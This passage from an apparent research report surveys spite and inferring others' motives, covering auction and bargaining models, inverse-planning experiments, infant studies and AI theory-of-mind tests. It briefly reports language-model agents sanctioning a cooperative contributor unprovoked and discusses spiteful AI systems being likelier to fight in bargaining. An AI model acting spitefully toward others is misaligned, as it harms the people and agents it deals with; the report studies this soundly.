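Many of the doubtful cases involve large firms. Aradhye, Lagziel and Solan (2025), in *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents*, describe Israel's 2020 auction of 5G radio spectrum, in which the Cellcom group paid 30% more than the Pelephone group for a worse bundle. Cellcom's chief executive tweeted that "we chose not to hurt the others, and they chose to hurt us". But these companies also compete for customers, and a competitor that overpays for spectrum has less money to compete with, so a purely selfish company might have made the same bids.

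Revenge is harder to classify. Macé and colleagues define spite as an intrinsic motivation, at least under some conditions, to frustrate others' preferences. Their definition includes a wish to hurt those who have done wrong. A vengeful person might punish someone in secret after their last encounter, which a person who punishes only to deter would have no reason to do.

Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*, contrast two earlier experiments with animals. Chimpanzees were most likely to take away a partner's food after the partner had stolen from them. Capuchin monkeys took away a partner's food when the partner had more, regardless of how the partner got it. Watson and colleagues call the chimpanzees' behaviour punishment and the capuchins' behaviour spite. In this report's terms, the capuchins look envious,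 and calling them spiteful would require evidence that they also took away the partner's food when they had more themselves.

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), language-model agents played a public goods game in which they could pay to sanction each other after seeing the contributions. Some of them sanctioned the most conspicuous contributor in the first round, when they had nothing to retaliate for. This doesn't establish spite, because the agents may have misunderstood what sanctions were for.

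In another experiment, reported in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), people could spend up to 40 tokens to destroy up to 100 tokens of someone else's bonus. At that rate, an agent with a fixed weight s would pay to destroy the bonus if s were above 0.4. However, the targets had earned their bonuses by looking up answers from a language model, and the experimenters designed the task to attract people who thought the money undeserved. Someone who destroyed a target's bonus might well have left an ordinary stranger's alone.

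Watson and colleagues came closer to isolating spite. They told 346 people that they could give up as many as 10 points to raise or lower an anonymous partner's score by three times that amount, and that the partner couldn't respond. With a fixed weight, harming is worthwhile if s is above 1/3, and helping if r is above 1/3. Only 8.4% harmed the partner, while 25.1% did nothing and 66.5% helped. Some of the 8.4% may have been confused, since 16 of them answered a question about their choice and only 9 of those correctly said they had reduced the partner's score. The word "partner" may also have encouraged kindness.

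Earlier experiments had found rates between 10% and 40%. Watson and colleagues suggest that these were too high because many experiments let people do harm for free, or let them choose only between harming and doing nothing. Kimbrough and Reiss (2012), in *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, deliberately made harm free. Their participants could raise the price another bidder paid in an auction without winning it themselves, and most did either no harm or as much as possible. The linear model predicts this split, because when harm is free, any s above zero leads to maximum harm. The experiment therefore shows which people have a positive s but not how large it is.

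### Spite in a stag hunt

Two hunters each choose between stag and hare. Catching a stag takes both of them and gives each a payoff of 4. A hunter who hunts stag alone gets 0, and hunting hare always gives 3.

| | The other hunts stag | The other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| You hunt stag | 4 for you, 4 for the other | 0 for you, 3 for the other |
| You hunt hare | 3 for you, 0 for the other | 3 for you, 3 for the other |

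Selfish hunters have two equilibria without randomising, both hunting stag and both hunting hare. If the companion hunts stag, a hunter with spite of strength s gets 4 − 4s from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare. Switching to hare lowers the hunter's own payoff by 1 and the companion's by 4, so the hunter switches if s is above 1/4. The stag equilibrium disappears even if only one hunter is this spiteful. Both hunting hare is an equilibrium at every s, because hunting stag alone lowers the hunter's own payoff without lowering the companion's.

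Weaker spite makes cooperation more fragile. A hunter is willing to go after the stag only if the probability that the other will do so is at least

3/(4 − 4s)

For hunting stag to be worthwhile, the chance that the other hunter also hunts stag must be at least 75% at s = 0, 83% at s = 0.1 and 94% at s = 0.2. Suspicion can have the same effect as spite. A selfish hunter who thinks there is a 30% chance that the other has s above 1/4 will hunt hare, even if the other is selfish too.

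In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, selfish players already defect, so making them spiteful changes nothing. Spite does the most damage in games where selfish agents would have cooperated.

### Why spiteful bidders bid too much

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A selfish bidder can do no better than to bid sincerely, which means bidding exactly what the item is worth to them. Bidding less risks missing a bargain, and bidding more risks paying more than the item is worth to them. This changes if bidders care about each other's payoffs, because the loser's bid sets the winner's price.

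In Morgan and colleagues' example there are two bidders, and each one's value for the item is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Bidder 1 has value v and full spite, s = 1. Bidder 2 bids sincerely. If bidder 1 bids b, she wins whenever bidder 2's value x is below b and pays x. Otherwise bidder 2 wins and gets x − b. Her expected utility is

∫₀ᵇ (v − x) dx − ∫ᵇ¹ (x − b) dx = bv + b − b² − 1/2

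where the second integral runs from b to 1. The slope with respect to b is v + 1 − 2b, which is zero at

b = (v + 1)/2

If the item is worth 0.6 to her, she bids 0.8. Compared with bidding 0.6, this makes no difference when bidder 2's value is below 0.6. When it is between 0.6 and 0.8, she wins and overpays, but at s = 1 her loss is offset by denying bidder 2 a gain of the same size. When it is above 0.8, which happens a fifth of the time, bidder 2 wins and pays 0.2 more, so the higher bid adds 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 to her expected utility. A bid of 0.9 would raise bidder 2's price by 0.3 but only a tenth of the time, which adds 0.03.

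Averaged over all her possible values, her expected utility is 1/12, compared with 0 if she bids sincerely. Her own payoff falls from 1/6 to 1/8, but her utility rises because bidder 2's payoff falls further, from 1/6 to 1/24.

### Equilibrium bids and the seller's revenue

Bidder 2 would not go on bidding sincerely if he were spiteful too. When both have the same s, the symmetric equilibrium of the second-price auction is

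b = [(1 + s)v + s]/(1 + 2s)

In a first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid, it is

b = (1 + s)v/(2 + s)

At s = 1, a bidder with a value of 0.6 bids 0.73 in the second-price auction. In the first-price auction, the same bidder bids 0.4, up from 0.3 when both are selfish. In the second-price auction, the increase over the selfish bid is greatest for bidders with low values, who will probably lose and so set the other's price. A bidder with a value of 1 still bids 1. In the first-price auction, the increase grows with the bidder's value, because a losing bid doesn't affect the price and bidders can harm each other only by winning.

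These formulas give the seller's average revenue with two bidders.

| s | First-price auction | Second-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Without limit | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Selfish bidders pay the same on average in first-price and second-price auctions. Brandt and colleagues found that even slight spite makes the second-price auction raise more revenue, and that the two raise the same amount again only when the bidders are completely malicious. With two bidders, the gap in Morgan and colleagues' formula widens until s = 1, although they remark that it shrinks as spite increases. In every row of the table the item still goes to the person who values it most, so the extra revenue is a transfer from the winner to the seller.

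With more bidders, the second-price formula stays the same, while first-price bids move closer to the bidders' values. In an English auction, where the price rises until one bidder is left, Morgan and colleagues find an equilibrium in which bidders drop out at their own values while three or more remain, because a bidder who leaves then doesn't set the final price. Only the last two bidders overbid. *Optimal Auctions for Spiteful Bidders* (Tang and Sandholm, 2012) shows that a seller who wants to maximize revenue from spiteful bidders should sometimes pay the losers.

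Spite has a much larger effect when bidders know each other's values. *Asymmetric Spite in Auctions* (Sharma and Sandholm, 2010) gives the example of an item worth 5 to A and 10 to B, who both have s = 0.1. In an English auction, a selfish A would stop at 5. The slightly spiteful A can safely keep bidding until about 9.5, because B prefers winning to losing at any lower price. B therefore pays nearly twice as much.

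### Bidders with unequal spite

Sharma and Sandholm also let the two bidders differ in spite, with values again between 0 and 1 and unknown to each other. They find that each bidder follows the usual formula but with an "expressed" spite in place of s. For A it is

s of A × (1 − s of B)/(1 − s of A)

If A has a spite of 0.1 and B has a spite of 0.7, their expressed spites are 0.03 and 2.1, so the difference between them grows. In a first-price auction where A values the item at 0.9 and B values it at 0.7, A then bids 0.46 and B bids 0.53. B wins despite valuing the item less, which can't happen when both are equally spiteful.

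However, these bids can't be an equilibrium. Under the formula, A never bids more than 0.51, so B could win for certain by bidding just above that and would save nearly 0.02. The formula fails whenever it gives one bidder a bid above the other's highest possible bid. The more spiteful bidder should still bid higher, because it still has more reason to.

Their claim about revenue is less secure. For spites of 0.9 and 0.1, they report revenue of 0.63 from the first-price auction and 0.49 from the second-price auction, the reverse of the usual ranking. But their calculation gives some bidders a probability of winning above 1. Correcting this while keeping the same bids gives 0.50 and 0.46. The first-price auction still earns more, but the gap is much smaller, and bidders would want to change those bids.

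### Do real bidders overbid out of spite?

People in laboratory auctions often bid more than the theory of selfish bidders predicts, and spite is one of several explanations. Another is risk aversion, since a cautious bidder in a first-price auction bids higher to improve the chance of winning. Morgan and colleagues prove that bids in first-price auctions can't be used to tell the two apart, because for every level of spite, some level of risk aversion leads to the same bids. Bids in second-price auctions can be used for this, since even a risk-averse bidder should bid what the item is worth to them.

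Some people may enjoy winning, which would raise every bid by the same amount, even for bidders with very low values. Morgan and colleagues cite an experiment by Holt and Sherman with two-bidder first-price auctions, in which bids were about two-thirds of the bidder's value, with no fixed amount added. This fits s = 1, or the matching level of risk aversion, better than it fits a love of winning.

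Bartling and Netzer (2014), in *An Externality-Robust Auction*, tested whether spite contributes to overbidding in second-price auctions by comparing bids against people with bids against a computer, which subjects could not harm. Subjects bid about 10% above their values against another person but only about 4% above against a computer, so more than half of the overbidding seems to depend on there being someone to harm. Joy of winning may explain some of the rest, since subjects who scored higher on a separate measure of it tended to bid more.

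Kirchkamp and Mill (2019), in *Spite vs. risk*, measured each subject's spite and risk aversion separately and compared them with the subject's bids. They used a second-price all-pay auction, where the higher bidder gets the prize but both pay the lower bid. Risk aversion should lower bids in this auction, while spite should raise them except when the bidder values the prize highly. Spite explained the bids better than risk aversion did, but risk aversion seemed to be the better predictor in an ordinary first-price auction.

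Bidding also depends on what bidders know about each other. In *Spite and Reciprocity in Auctions* (2011), Nishimura and colleagues told some subjects both bidders' values. The lower-value bidder then overbid about half the time, but when values were private, subjects bid close to their own values. This looks more like envy than like a fixed s, which should produce overbidding in both conditions. The private-value result also conflicts with that of Bartling and Netzer, whose bidders overbid without knowing each other's values.

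Nishimura and colleagues also allow for retaliation. Suppose an item is worth 800 yen to one bidder and 700 to the other, who spitefully bids 750. If the first bidder expects this and bids 740, the spiteful bidder wins, pays 740 and loses 40 yen. The threat of retaliation limits how far spiteful bidders bid above what the item is worth to them.

### Auctions that are safe from spite

Aradhye and colleagues ask which auctions would work if bidders had the weakest possible form of spite, where a bidder harms others only when doing so costs the bidder nothing. A second-price auction fails, because a losing bidder can raise the winner's price by bidding just below the winner's bid, and still pay nothing. They prove that if truthful bidding must be best for every possible set of values and no truthful bidder may lose money, the seller can only make take-it-or-leave-it offers, in a fixed order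 and at prices fixed in advance. If the seller must also treat all bidders alike, or never sell to anyone but the highest bidder, the only auction left is one that never sells anything.

Bartling and Netzer designed an auction that works even when bidders are spiteful. It sells to the highest bidder and raises as much on average as a second-price auction with selfish bidders. The winner pays their own bid, and every bidder gets a bonus that rises with their bid, even if they lose. With two bidders and values from 1 to 100, a bid of 50 earns a bonus of 12.25. Because of the bonus, bidders do best by bidding their true value. A winner who does so pays exactly what the item is worth to them, so outbidding them wouldn't hurt them. In laboratory experiments, people bid their true values on average, against both humans and computers.

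This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because Aradhye and colleagues don't let the seller pay the bidders. They also require truthful bidding to be best whatever the others' values are. In Bartling and Netzer's auction, truthful bidding is best only on average, and to set the bonuses the seller has to know how likely each value is.

### Bargaining and fighting

Suppose two agents can split 100 units or fight over them, and that fighting leaves each with 30 in expectation. A fight therefore destroys 40 units. An agent with spite s who accepts a share of x gets x − s(100 − x), and fighting gives it 30 − 30s. It accepts if x is at least

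(30 + 70s)/(1 + s)

If both agents have the same s, they can agree to any deal that gives each of them at least this much, which leaves a range of 40(1 − s)/(1 + s) units.

| s for both | Least acceptable share | Acceptable shares for either agent | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 to 70 | 40 |
| 0.25 | 38 | 38 to 62 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 43.3 to 56.7 | 13.3 |
| 1 | 50 | Only 50 | 0 |

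At s = 1, an equal split is no better than a fight, since both leave the agents equally well off. Above 1, both agents prefer to fight. Macé and colleagues give two reasons why spite makes conflict more likely. A spiteful agent minds the destruction less because the other side suffers too, and it values victory more because the other side ends up with less.

If the agents differ in how spiteful they are, a deal is possible as long as the product of their strengths of spite is less than 1. Even an extremely spiteful agent can therefore settle with a selfish one (s = 0), but it will demand close to 70. Spite also improves an agent's terms if the other agent knows about it. When A has s = 0.5 and B is selfish, A gets between 43.3 and 70. The middle of that range gives A 56.7, compared with 50 if both were selfish.

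The model so far predicts no fights as long as the range is wider than zero, because each agent can work out what the other will accept. Fights can happen when an agent's spite is hidden. Suppose a selfish A can make B one final offer, and there is a 30% chance that B has s = 0.5 and a 70% chance that B is selfish. Either type of B would accept 43.3, which leaves A with 56.7. Only a selfish B would accept 30, so offering 30 gives A 70 if B is selfish and 30 if they fight, an average of 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58. A therefore offers 30, and they fight 30% of the time. If the chance of a spiteful B were above a third, A would offer 43.3 and they would never fight, so a higher chance of spite can lead to less fighting.

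The dollar auction is a standard model of how conflicts escalate. Two people bid for a dollar, the higher bidder gets it, and both pay what they bid. Bidding often escalates in experiments, although in theory selfish players should avoid this. *Spiteful Bidding in the Dollar Auction* (Waniek et al., 2015) shows that spite can produce the escalation in several versions of the game.

Macé and colleagues want developers to make AI systems less spiteful, even systems whose other goals the developers have failed to control. They acknowledge that a system with good aims might get worse deals if others saw it as less spiteful. In the example, if both agents start at s = 0.5 and A's spite then falls to zero, the range of possible deals doubles to 26.7 units, but the new deals all give A less than the old ones, between 30 and 43.3. Macé and colleagues expect this disadvantage to be small, because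 other agents may not know that A has changed or may have already committed to a strategy. If B doesn't know, it has no reason to lower its offers, and A will no longer start a fight over an offer of 40.

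## Inferring helping and hindering from what agents do

In the last bargaining example, A knew only that there was a 30% chance that B was spiteful. If A had first watched B deal with somebody else, it could have replaced the 30% with a better estimate. To do that, A would need a way to infer what B wanted from what B did.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described the forward half of this reasoning in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). To take the intentional stance towards something is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it would believe and want in its position, and predict that it will act accordingly. For example, someone playing against a chess computer can predict many of its moves by assuming that it wants to win, whether or not it really wants anything. Ullman and colleagues cite Dennett for the principle behind their maze model, that agents tend to act efficiently towards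 their goals, given what they believe. Inverse planning uses this principle in reverse to infer goals from actions.

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed adults a film of moving geometric shapes, and most viewers described the shapes as agents with social goals. The viewers may have been responding to simple visual cues, such as a triangle pushing a circle in the direction the circle was already going, or working out what plan would have produced the movements. Ullman and colleagues built a model of each explanation to test which better matched people's judgements.

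### From goals to actions and back

The inverse-planning model has four steps.

1. Plan for Small. Small wants to reach either the flower or the tree. At each moment it gets a reward that depends on where it is, less a cost of 1 for moving or 0.1 for staying put. The reward is highest at the goal and falls steadily with distance. If it is 1 at the flower and fades out at a distance of 2.5 squares, it is 0.6 one square away and 0.2 two squares away. (A flower is pleasant from across a room, whereas a drinking fountain is useful only to someone standing next to it.) For every position and move, the model adds the reward now to the expected rewards later, counting each later step at 0.99 of the one before. This is a Markov decision problem, or MDP, a planning problem in which what happens next depends only on the present situation and the action taken. Small expects Large to move at random.

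2. Plan for Large. If Large has a social goal, its reward is

   ρ × Small's expected reward − the cost of Large's own action

Large uses the plan from step 1 to predict what Small will do. The weight ρ is the welfare weight r under another letter and is unrelated to Charness and Rabin's ρ.

3. Turn the plans into probabilities. Both agents use softmax choice with β = 2.

4. Apply Bayes' rule. For each possible goal, the observer multiplies the probability of the goal before seeing anything (the prior) by the probability that an agent with that goal would have acted as Large did. Dividing each product by their total gives the probability of each goal after seeing the actions.

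In the fourth step the observer doesn't know Small's goal either, so the model evaluates every combination of goals for the two agents. It also averages over strengths of concern, with ρ ranging from 1 to 9 for a helper.

### One step with numbers

Suppose Large can push the boulder out of Small's way, at a cost of 1, or stay put, at a cost of 0.1. Pushing raises Small's expected reward by 1. The observer initially thinks Large is equally likely to be helping, indifferent or hindering. A helping Large with ρ = 2 gets 2 × 1 − 1 = 1 from pushing and −0.1 from staying, so it pushes with probability exp(2)/(exp(2) + exp(−0.2)) = 0.90.

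| Large's motive | Utility of pushing | Utility of staying | Chance of pushing | Probability of motive after a push | After staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping, ρ = 2 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| Indifferent, ρ = 0 | −1 | −0.1 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| Hindering, ρ = −2 | −3 | −0.1 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.51 |

The 0.86 is 0.90 divided by the sum of the three chances of pushing. A second push of the same kind would raise it to 0.98.

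Staying is evidence against a strong helper, but it barely distinguishes a hinderer from an indifferent agent, because neither has a reason to push. It is only weak evidence against a mild helper, who usually wouldn't push either. With weights of 0.5, 0 and −0.5 instead, staying would leave the probabilities of helping, indifference and hindering at 0.28, 0.34 and 0.38, close to the equal chances they started with.

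The inference from staying also depends on Large's other options. If Large could have blocked the path, leaving itself and Small each 1 unit worse off, a hinderer would usually have blocked and a helper would usually have pushed. The probability that Large is indifferent, given that it stayed, would then be 0.79.

A helper may also stay put because it doesn't know what the other agent wants. If there is a 50% chance that Large doesn't know Small's goal, and an ignorant Large behaves as if it were indifferent, the probability that Large is a helper, given that it stayed put, rises from 0.05 to 0.21. In *Help me help you* (Kumar and Steyvers, 2023), 80 pairs of people played a game with coloured blocks. One player had a secret goal, such as moving all the blue blocks to a certain room, and the other could either move a block to help or pass. Although the experimenters had encouraged the players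 to cooperate, the helpers passed on more than 40% of their first turns. They passed less often later, once they had seen more of the other player's moves.

The players with the secret goal also made it easy to infer. In one arrangement of the blocks, two first moves would have brought the player equally close to the goal, but one was consistent with six possible goals and the other with twelve. Players' useful first moves tended to rule out more goals than randomly chosen useful moves would have. An observer who assumes that the player cares only about progress will learn less from the move than the player intended.

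The priors matter too, especially when the evidence is weak. Only 8.4% of people did harm in Watson and colleagues' experiment. If the observer used that experiment's shares as priors for the boulder, the probability of hindering, given that the agent stayed, would be 0.23 instead of 0.51, and indifference would be the most likely motive.

So far the observer has known what Small wants, but it may have to infer that too. Large's push towards the flower helps Small if Small wants the flower and hinders it if Small wants the tree. Suppose Small's earlier steps make it 80% likely that Small wants the flower, and the push is worth 1 to Small if it does and −1 if it wants the tree. With the same costs and weights as before, the probabilities are 0.69 that Large is helping, 0.17 that it is hindering and 0.14 that it is indifferent. Actions that reveal Small's goal therefore also help to reveal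 Large's.

### What people saw in the maze

In Ullman and colleagues' experiment, 20 adults watched 24 scenarios, half of them with a boulder. They saw each 16-frame video in full and in three shortened versions, which made 96 stimuli. After each one, they chose one of four goals for Large and rated their confidence.

The visual-cue model used ten cues, such as how far Large had just moved and how close it was to Small. The table gives each model's correlation with people's average judgements.

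| Large's goal | Inverse planning | Visual cues |
|---|---|---|
| Flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Helping | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Hindering | 0.81 | 0.66 |

The cue-based model did slightly better than inverse planning for the flower and the tree, where it is enough to notice what Large is approaching. It did as well as inverse planning at identifying whether Large had a social goal, but poorly at distinguishing helping from hindering, where the correlation was 0.44 for cues and 0.73 for inverse planning. A helper and a hinderer both stay near Small and move boulders, and they differ mainly in how their movements affect Small's chances of reaching its goal.

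In one scenario, Large moves over both the flower and the tree, so at first it might want either object. It then steps off the goal and into Small's path. This single step strongly shifted both people's judgments and the inverse-planning model's inferences toward hindering, while the cue model's output was still inconclusive eight frames later.

Ullman and colleagues fitted the cue model directly to the subjects' judgements, which gave it an advantage in this comparison. But it transferred poorly. When they fitted it to the scenarios without a boulder and tested it on those with one, the correlation was only 0.42, and the other way round it was 0.36. They also chose the inverse-planning model's parameter ranges for their good fit, so its figures aren't pure predictions either. A close match to people's average answers doesn't establish that people reach those answers by computing plans.

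By the end of the full videos, people and the inverse-planning model favoured the same goal in 23 of the 24 scenarios. They disagreed more often early on. In one case, Small is at the entrance to the room with the flower when Large comes up from below, pushes Small one step closer to the flower and goes off to the tree. People took this as strong evidence of helping. Under the model it was not strong evidence, because Small was already so close to the flower that a helper would not have needed to push.

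The worked example shows why redundant help is weak evidence in the model. If the push raised Small's reward by 0.2 instead of 1, the probability of helping after a push would be 0.56, not 0.86. People may credit the gesture more than its effect. A model of how people judge help should allow for that, but the original model may be better for predicting what Large will do next.

### When each agent is reading the other

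In the maze, Large has either a social goal or an interest in one of the objects, never both, and Small pays no attention to Large's motives. Tejwani, Kuo and colleagues (2021), in *Social Interactions as Recursive MDPs*, removed both restrictions. An agent's reward in their model is

own physical reward + weight × its estimate of the other's reward − the cost of its action

The other agent's reward may include concern for the first agent, so the modeller has to decide how many levels of this to allow. A level 0 agent considers only its own physical goal. A level 1 agent can help or hinder, but assumes that the other agent has only a physical goal. A level 2 agent allows that the other may be trying to help or hinder it.

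In one scenario, a yellow robot wants to water a tree. It can move a yellow watering can easily and a red one only with difficulty. A red robot that wants to help carries the yellow can towards the tree. At level 1, the yellow robot doesn't realise that this is help and follows the red robot around. At level 2, it works out where the red robot is going and meets it there. If the red robot is hindering, a level 1 yellow robot keeps trying and failing to get the yellow can, while a level 2 yellow robot gives up on it and uses the heavier red can. So even a selfish agent can do better by recognising the other's motive.

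Twelve people watched videos of 98 scenarios, each at both levels, and judged how much the robots wanted to help or hinder each other. Their judgements had a correlation of 0.83 with the recursive model's estimates, compared with 0.76 for Ullman and colleagues' model and 0.19 for a cue-based one. (The paper's text gives 0.89, 0.81 and 0.23, but the ranking is the same.) The recursive model did better mainly on level 2 agents. However, Tejwani and colleagues had used that model to generate the robots' behaviour, which gave it an advantage. The result shows that people can recognise the motives the model produces, but it is weaker evidence of how well the model would infer the motives of real people.

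The weight in this model is the same as r only at level 1. Suppose both robots put a weight of 2 on each other's reward, and leave out the costs of moving. At level 1, a robot maximises own + 2 × other, so r is 2. At level 2 it also takes into account the other's concern for it, and maximises

own + 2 × (other + 2 × own) = 5 × own + 2 × other

which makes r only 0.4. These are the weights from Pearce's example, where solving for both utilities at once gave an absurd answer. Stopping after a fixed number of levels always gives an answer, but the answer depends on where the modeller stops.

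### Friends, strangers and enemies

The maze and the watering cans require a plan for every position. Jern and Kemp (2014), in *Reasoning about social choices and social relationships*, applied the same reasoning to a single choice. Alice picks one of two kinds of candy, and both she and Bob receive the kind she picks. Her utility is

her weight on herself × her own enjoyment ± her weight on Bob × what she believes he will enjoy

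where the two weights add up to one. In the basic version of the model, the sign is plus if they are friends and minus if they are enemies. If they are strangers, the sign can be either, but Alice puts more weight on herself than on Bob.

A simplified case shows what an observer can learn. Alice and Bob each prefer one candy to the other by the same amount, Alice always picks the option with the higher utility, and all the weights and relationships the model allows are equally likely.

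| What Alice does | Friends | Strangers | Enemies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up her favourite for Bob's different favourite | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks her own favourite, which isn't Bob's | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Picks the candy they both like | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Picks the candy they both like less | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first and last rows are conclusive because Alice gives something up. In the middle rows, she picks what she would have picked for herself anyway, so the observer learns little.

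Jern and Kemp gave 80 people three of four facts (Alice's favourite, what she thought Bob's favourite was, their relationship, and her choice) and asked them to infer the fourth. Across the 22 versions of the problem, the basic model's correlation with people's average answers was 0.91, compared with 0.71 for a model that did not distinguish between the relationships.

Where the basic model's predictions were wrong, people seemed to be making assumptions that weren't in the model. They expected Alice to care more about a friend's enjoyment than her own (a welfare weight r above 1), to be mildly well disposed to a stranger (r between 0 and 1), and to care more about her own enjoyment than about spoiling an enemy's (r between −1 and 0). Adding these assumptions raised the correlation to 0.96, although Jern and Kemp chose them after seeing the data. An r above 1 may be realistic when the stakes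 are candy, but probably not when they are a month's wages.

All these methods pick the most likely motive from a short list. Applying Bayes' rule in the same way to a finer range of weights gives a numerical estimate of the weight r. Players who reward or punish others for their intentions must first make the same kind of inference.

### Do infants tell helpers from hinderers?

People may begin to infer motives from plans in infancy. In 2007 the psychologists Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants, some only six months old, a figure that tried and failed to climb a hill. One character pushed it up from below and another pushed it down. When the infants could reach for one of the two characters, they tended to choose the helper.

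An infant could choose the helper without understanding what the climber wanted. In the original show, the climber jumped excitedly after being helped, and in 2012 Scarf and colleagues found that infants preferred the hinderer if the climber jumped after being hindered instead. A later study by Hamlin found that infants preferred the helper even when the climber didn't jump. But the helper also moved in the same direction as the climber, so infants may have chosen it because they like characters that imitate others.

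A later puppet experiment separated these cues from the goal. A bear kept trying to open one of two boxes, and two rabbits took turns helping it lift the lid so that it could grab the toy inside. A pair of hands then swapped the toys between the boxes. One rabbit opened the box the bear had been trying to open, which now held the wrong toy. The other opened the box that now held the bear's toy. Of 24 toddlers aged 15 months, 21 reached for the rabbit that had opened the box with the bear's toy. Of 24 infants aged eight months, 20 reached for the rabbit that had opened the box with the wrong toy.

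Eight-month-old infants have trouble seeing that someone opens a box to get what is inside, and may have thought that the bear just wanted the box open. On that reading, both age groups preferred the rabbit that gave the bear what they thought it wanted. The infants could also have preferred the rabbit that imitated the bear, but a preference for imitation can't easily explain the toddlers' choice.

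Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, tested an earlier step in this reasoning, inferring how much an agent values a goal from the effort it makes to reach it. Infants watched a character jump a low barrier to reach one target but refuse a medium one. For another target, it jumped the medium barrier but refused a high one. When the character could then reach either target with equal ease, infants looked longer if it chose the one it had made less effort for, which suggests that they were surprised. The results were similar with ramps of different steepness and gaps of different widths. Across the 80 infants in the three experiments, looking times averaged 27.0 seconds when the character chose that target and 21.6 seconds when it chose the other. So infants seem able to weigh rewards against costs, although the character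 was acting for itself and not helping anyone.

The evidence that infants prefer helpers has weakened. The ManyBabies 4 project repeated the hill experiment in many laboratories and found evidence against such a preference in the hill show (*Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, 2024). The effect is either smaller than earlier studies suggested, absent, or slower to develop. Infants may still notice the difference between helping and hindering without preferring either character. The project didn't directly test the box experiment, but that experiment had only 24 children in each age group and used the same measure, reaching for a puppet. For now, the evidence for inverse planning is much stronger in adults than in infants.

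### Tests of AI models

*MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2024) tested AI models on 225 interactions between two people in a simulated home, presented partly in video and partly in text. In one, Kevin is looking for a magazine and Jessica sends him to a cabinet that doesn't contain it. The model has to assume that Jessica knows what is in the cabinet, and say whether she is helping, hindering or indifferent.

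People answered 94.4% of the questions about social goals correctly. GPT-4o got 39.6% right and Gemini 1.5 Pro 43.9%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. The models often confused deliberate hindering with attempts to help that failed because the helper was mistaken.

Shi and colleagues then used the same two models as parts of an inverse planner. Gemini turned the video into a list of actions. GPT-4o estimated how likely the person's actions and words would be under each hypothesis about their beliefs and motives, and the program combined these estimates using Bayes' rule. This raised accuracy on social goals to 67.7%. Across all questions, accuracy was 76.6% with inverse planning and 55.3% without it. Shi and colleagues explain the improvement by arguing that it is easier for a language model to produce the lie a hinderer would tell than to recognise a lie as hindering.

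These models are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do. Newer tests rely less on text. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) uses animations of two triangles, derived from Heider and Simmel's film, to test whether models can infer intentions from movement alone.

In other tests, models take part in the interaction. In *Belief Without Behavior*, Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026) had 13 models, 11 of which could process images, control pairs of agents that could speak, move, look around and change their facial expressions. The agents met in cooperative and competitive situations. Most models couldn't produce movements and glances that pointed consistently in one direction. Even when an agent gave a clear signal, the other agents that ran on vision-language models failed to interpret it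 and respond. Telling a model how many levels deep to reason about the other agent didn't reliably change its behaviour in the expected way. This task is harder than naming a motive after watching a video, because an agent has to infer the other's motive while choosing what to do.

### Where the inference goes wrong

An observer who is wrong about what an agent believes can mistake help for harm. Shi and colleagues give the example of Sarah, who moves a book that David has just put on a desk. If she knows he wants it on the desk, she is hindering him, but if she thinks he wants it on the coffee table, she is helping. Their questions specify some of the beliefs and motives because the actions alone often fit several combinations.

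In the boulder example, suppose Large pushes the boulder into Small's way, at a cost of 1 to each. If the observer is sure that Large knows Small's goal, the probability of hindering is 0.86. If the observer allows a 30% chance that Large has that goal backwards, the probability of hindering falls to 0.60 and that of helping rises to 0.26. Jern and Kemp avoid part of this problem by using Alice's beliefs about Bob's taste rather than his real taste, but an observer outside the laboratory seldom knows what Alice believes.

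Observers can also mistake a side effect for an aim. Suppose the boulder that blocks Small's path also stands between Large and a tree, and reaching the tree is worth 2 to Large. An indifferent Large will then push the boulder 90% of the time. An observer who knows this and sees a push can hardly tell helping from indifference, with probabilities of 0.49 and 0.44. An observer who doesn't know that Large wants to reach the tree would put helping at 0.86. This mistake is most likely when the observer leaves the agent's own goals out of the possible motives, or assumes that an agent has only one goal at a time.

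Help towards a hopeless goal causes the opposite mistake. Ullman and colleagues point out that their model's helper acts only if the other agent has some chance of a worthwhile reward, whereas people often help others try for things they are very unlikely to get. If pushing the boulder raised Small's expected reward by only 0.06, because Small had a 1% chance of a reward of 6, seeing the push would raise the probability of helping only from the prior of 0.33 to 0.40. Someone who helps a friend train for a race the friend can't win would look almost indifferent. Ullman and colleagues suggest letting the helper's utility also depend on the other agent's value function, which measures how good that agent's prospects are from its current state.

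More observations of the same kind won't necessarily correct these mistakes. If Large pushes the boulder every day on its way to the tree, an observer who doesn't know about the tree will only become more certain that Large is helping. The observer would learn more by watching Large on a day when the tree is out of reach or Small is going somewhere else.

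## Responding to what others intend

An agent with a fixed weight r treats another agent the same way however that agent behaves, but people don't. *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003) reports an ultimatum game experiment in which the proposer could choose between only two ways of dividing 10 points. One always gave 8 to the proposer and 2 to the responder, and the other varied. As usual, both players got nothing if the responder rejected the offer.

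| The proposer's other option (proposer–responder) | Responders who rejected 8–2 |
|---|---|
| 5–5 | 44% |
| 2–8 | 27% |
| None | 18% |
| 10–0 | 9% |

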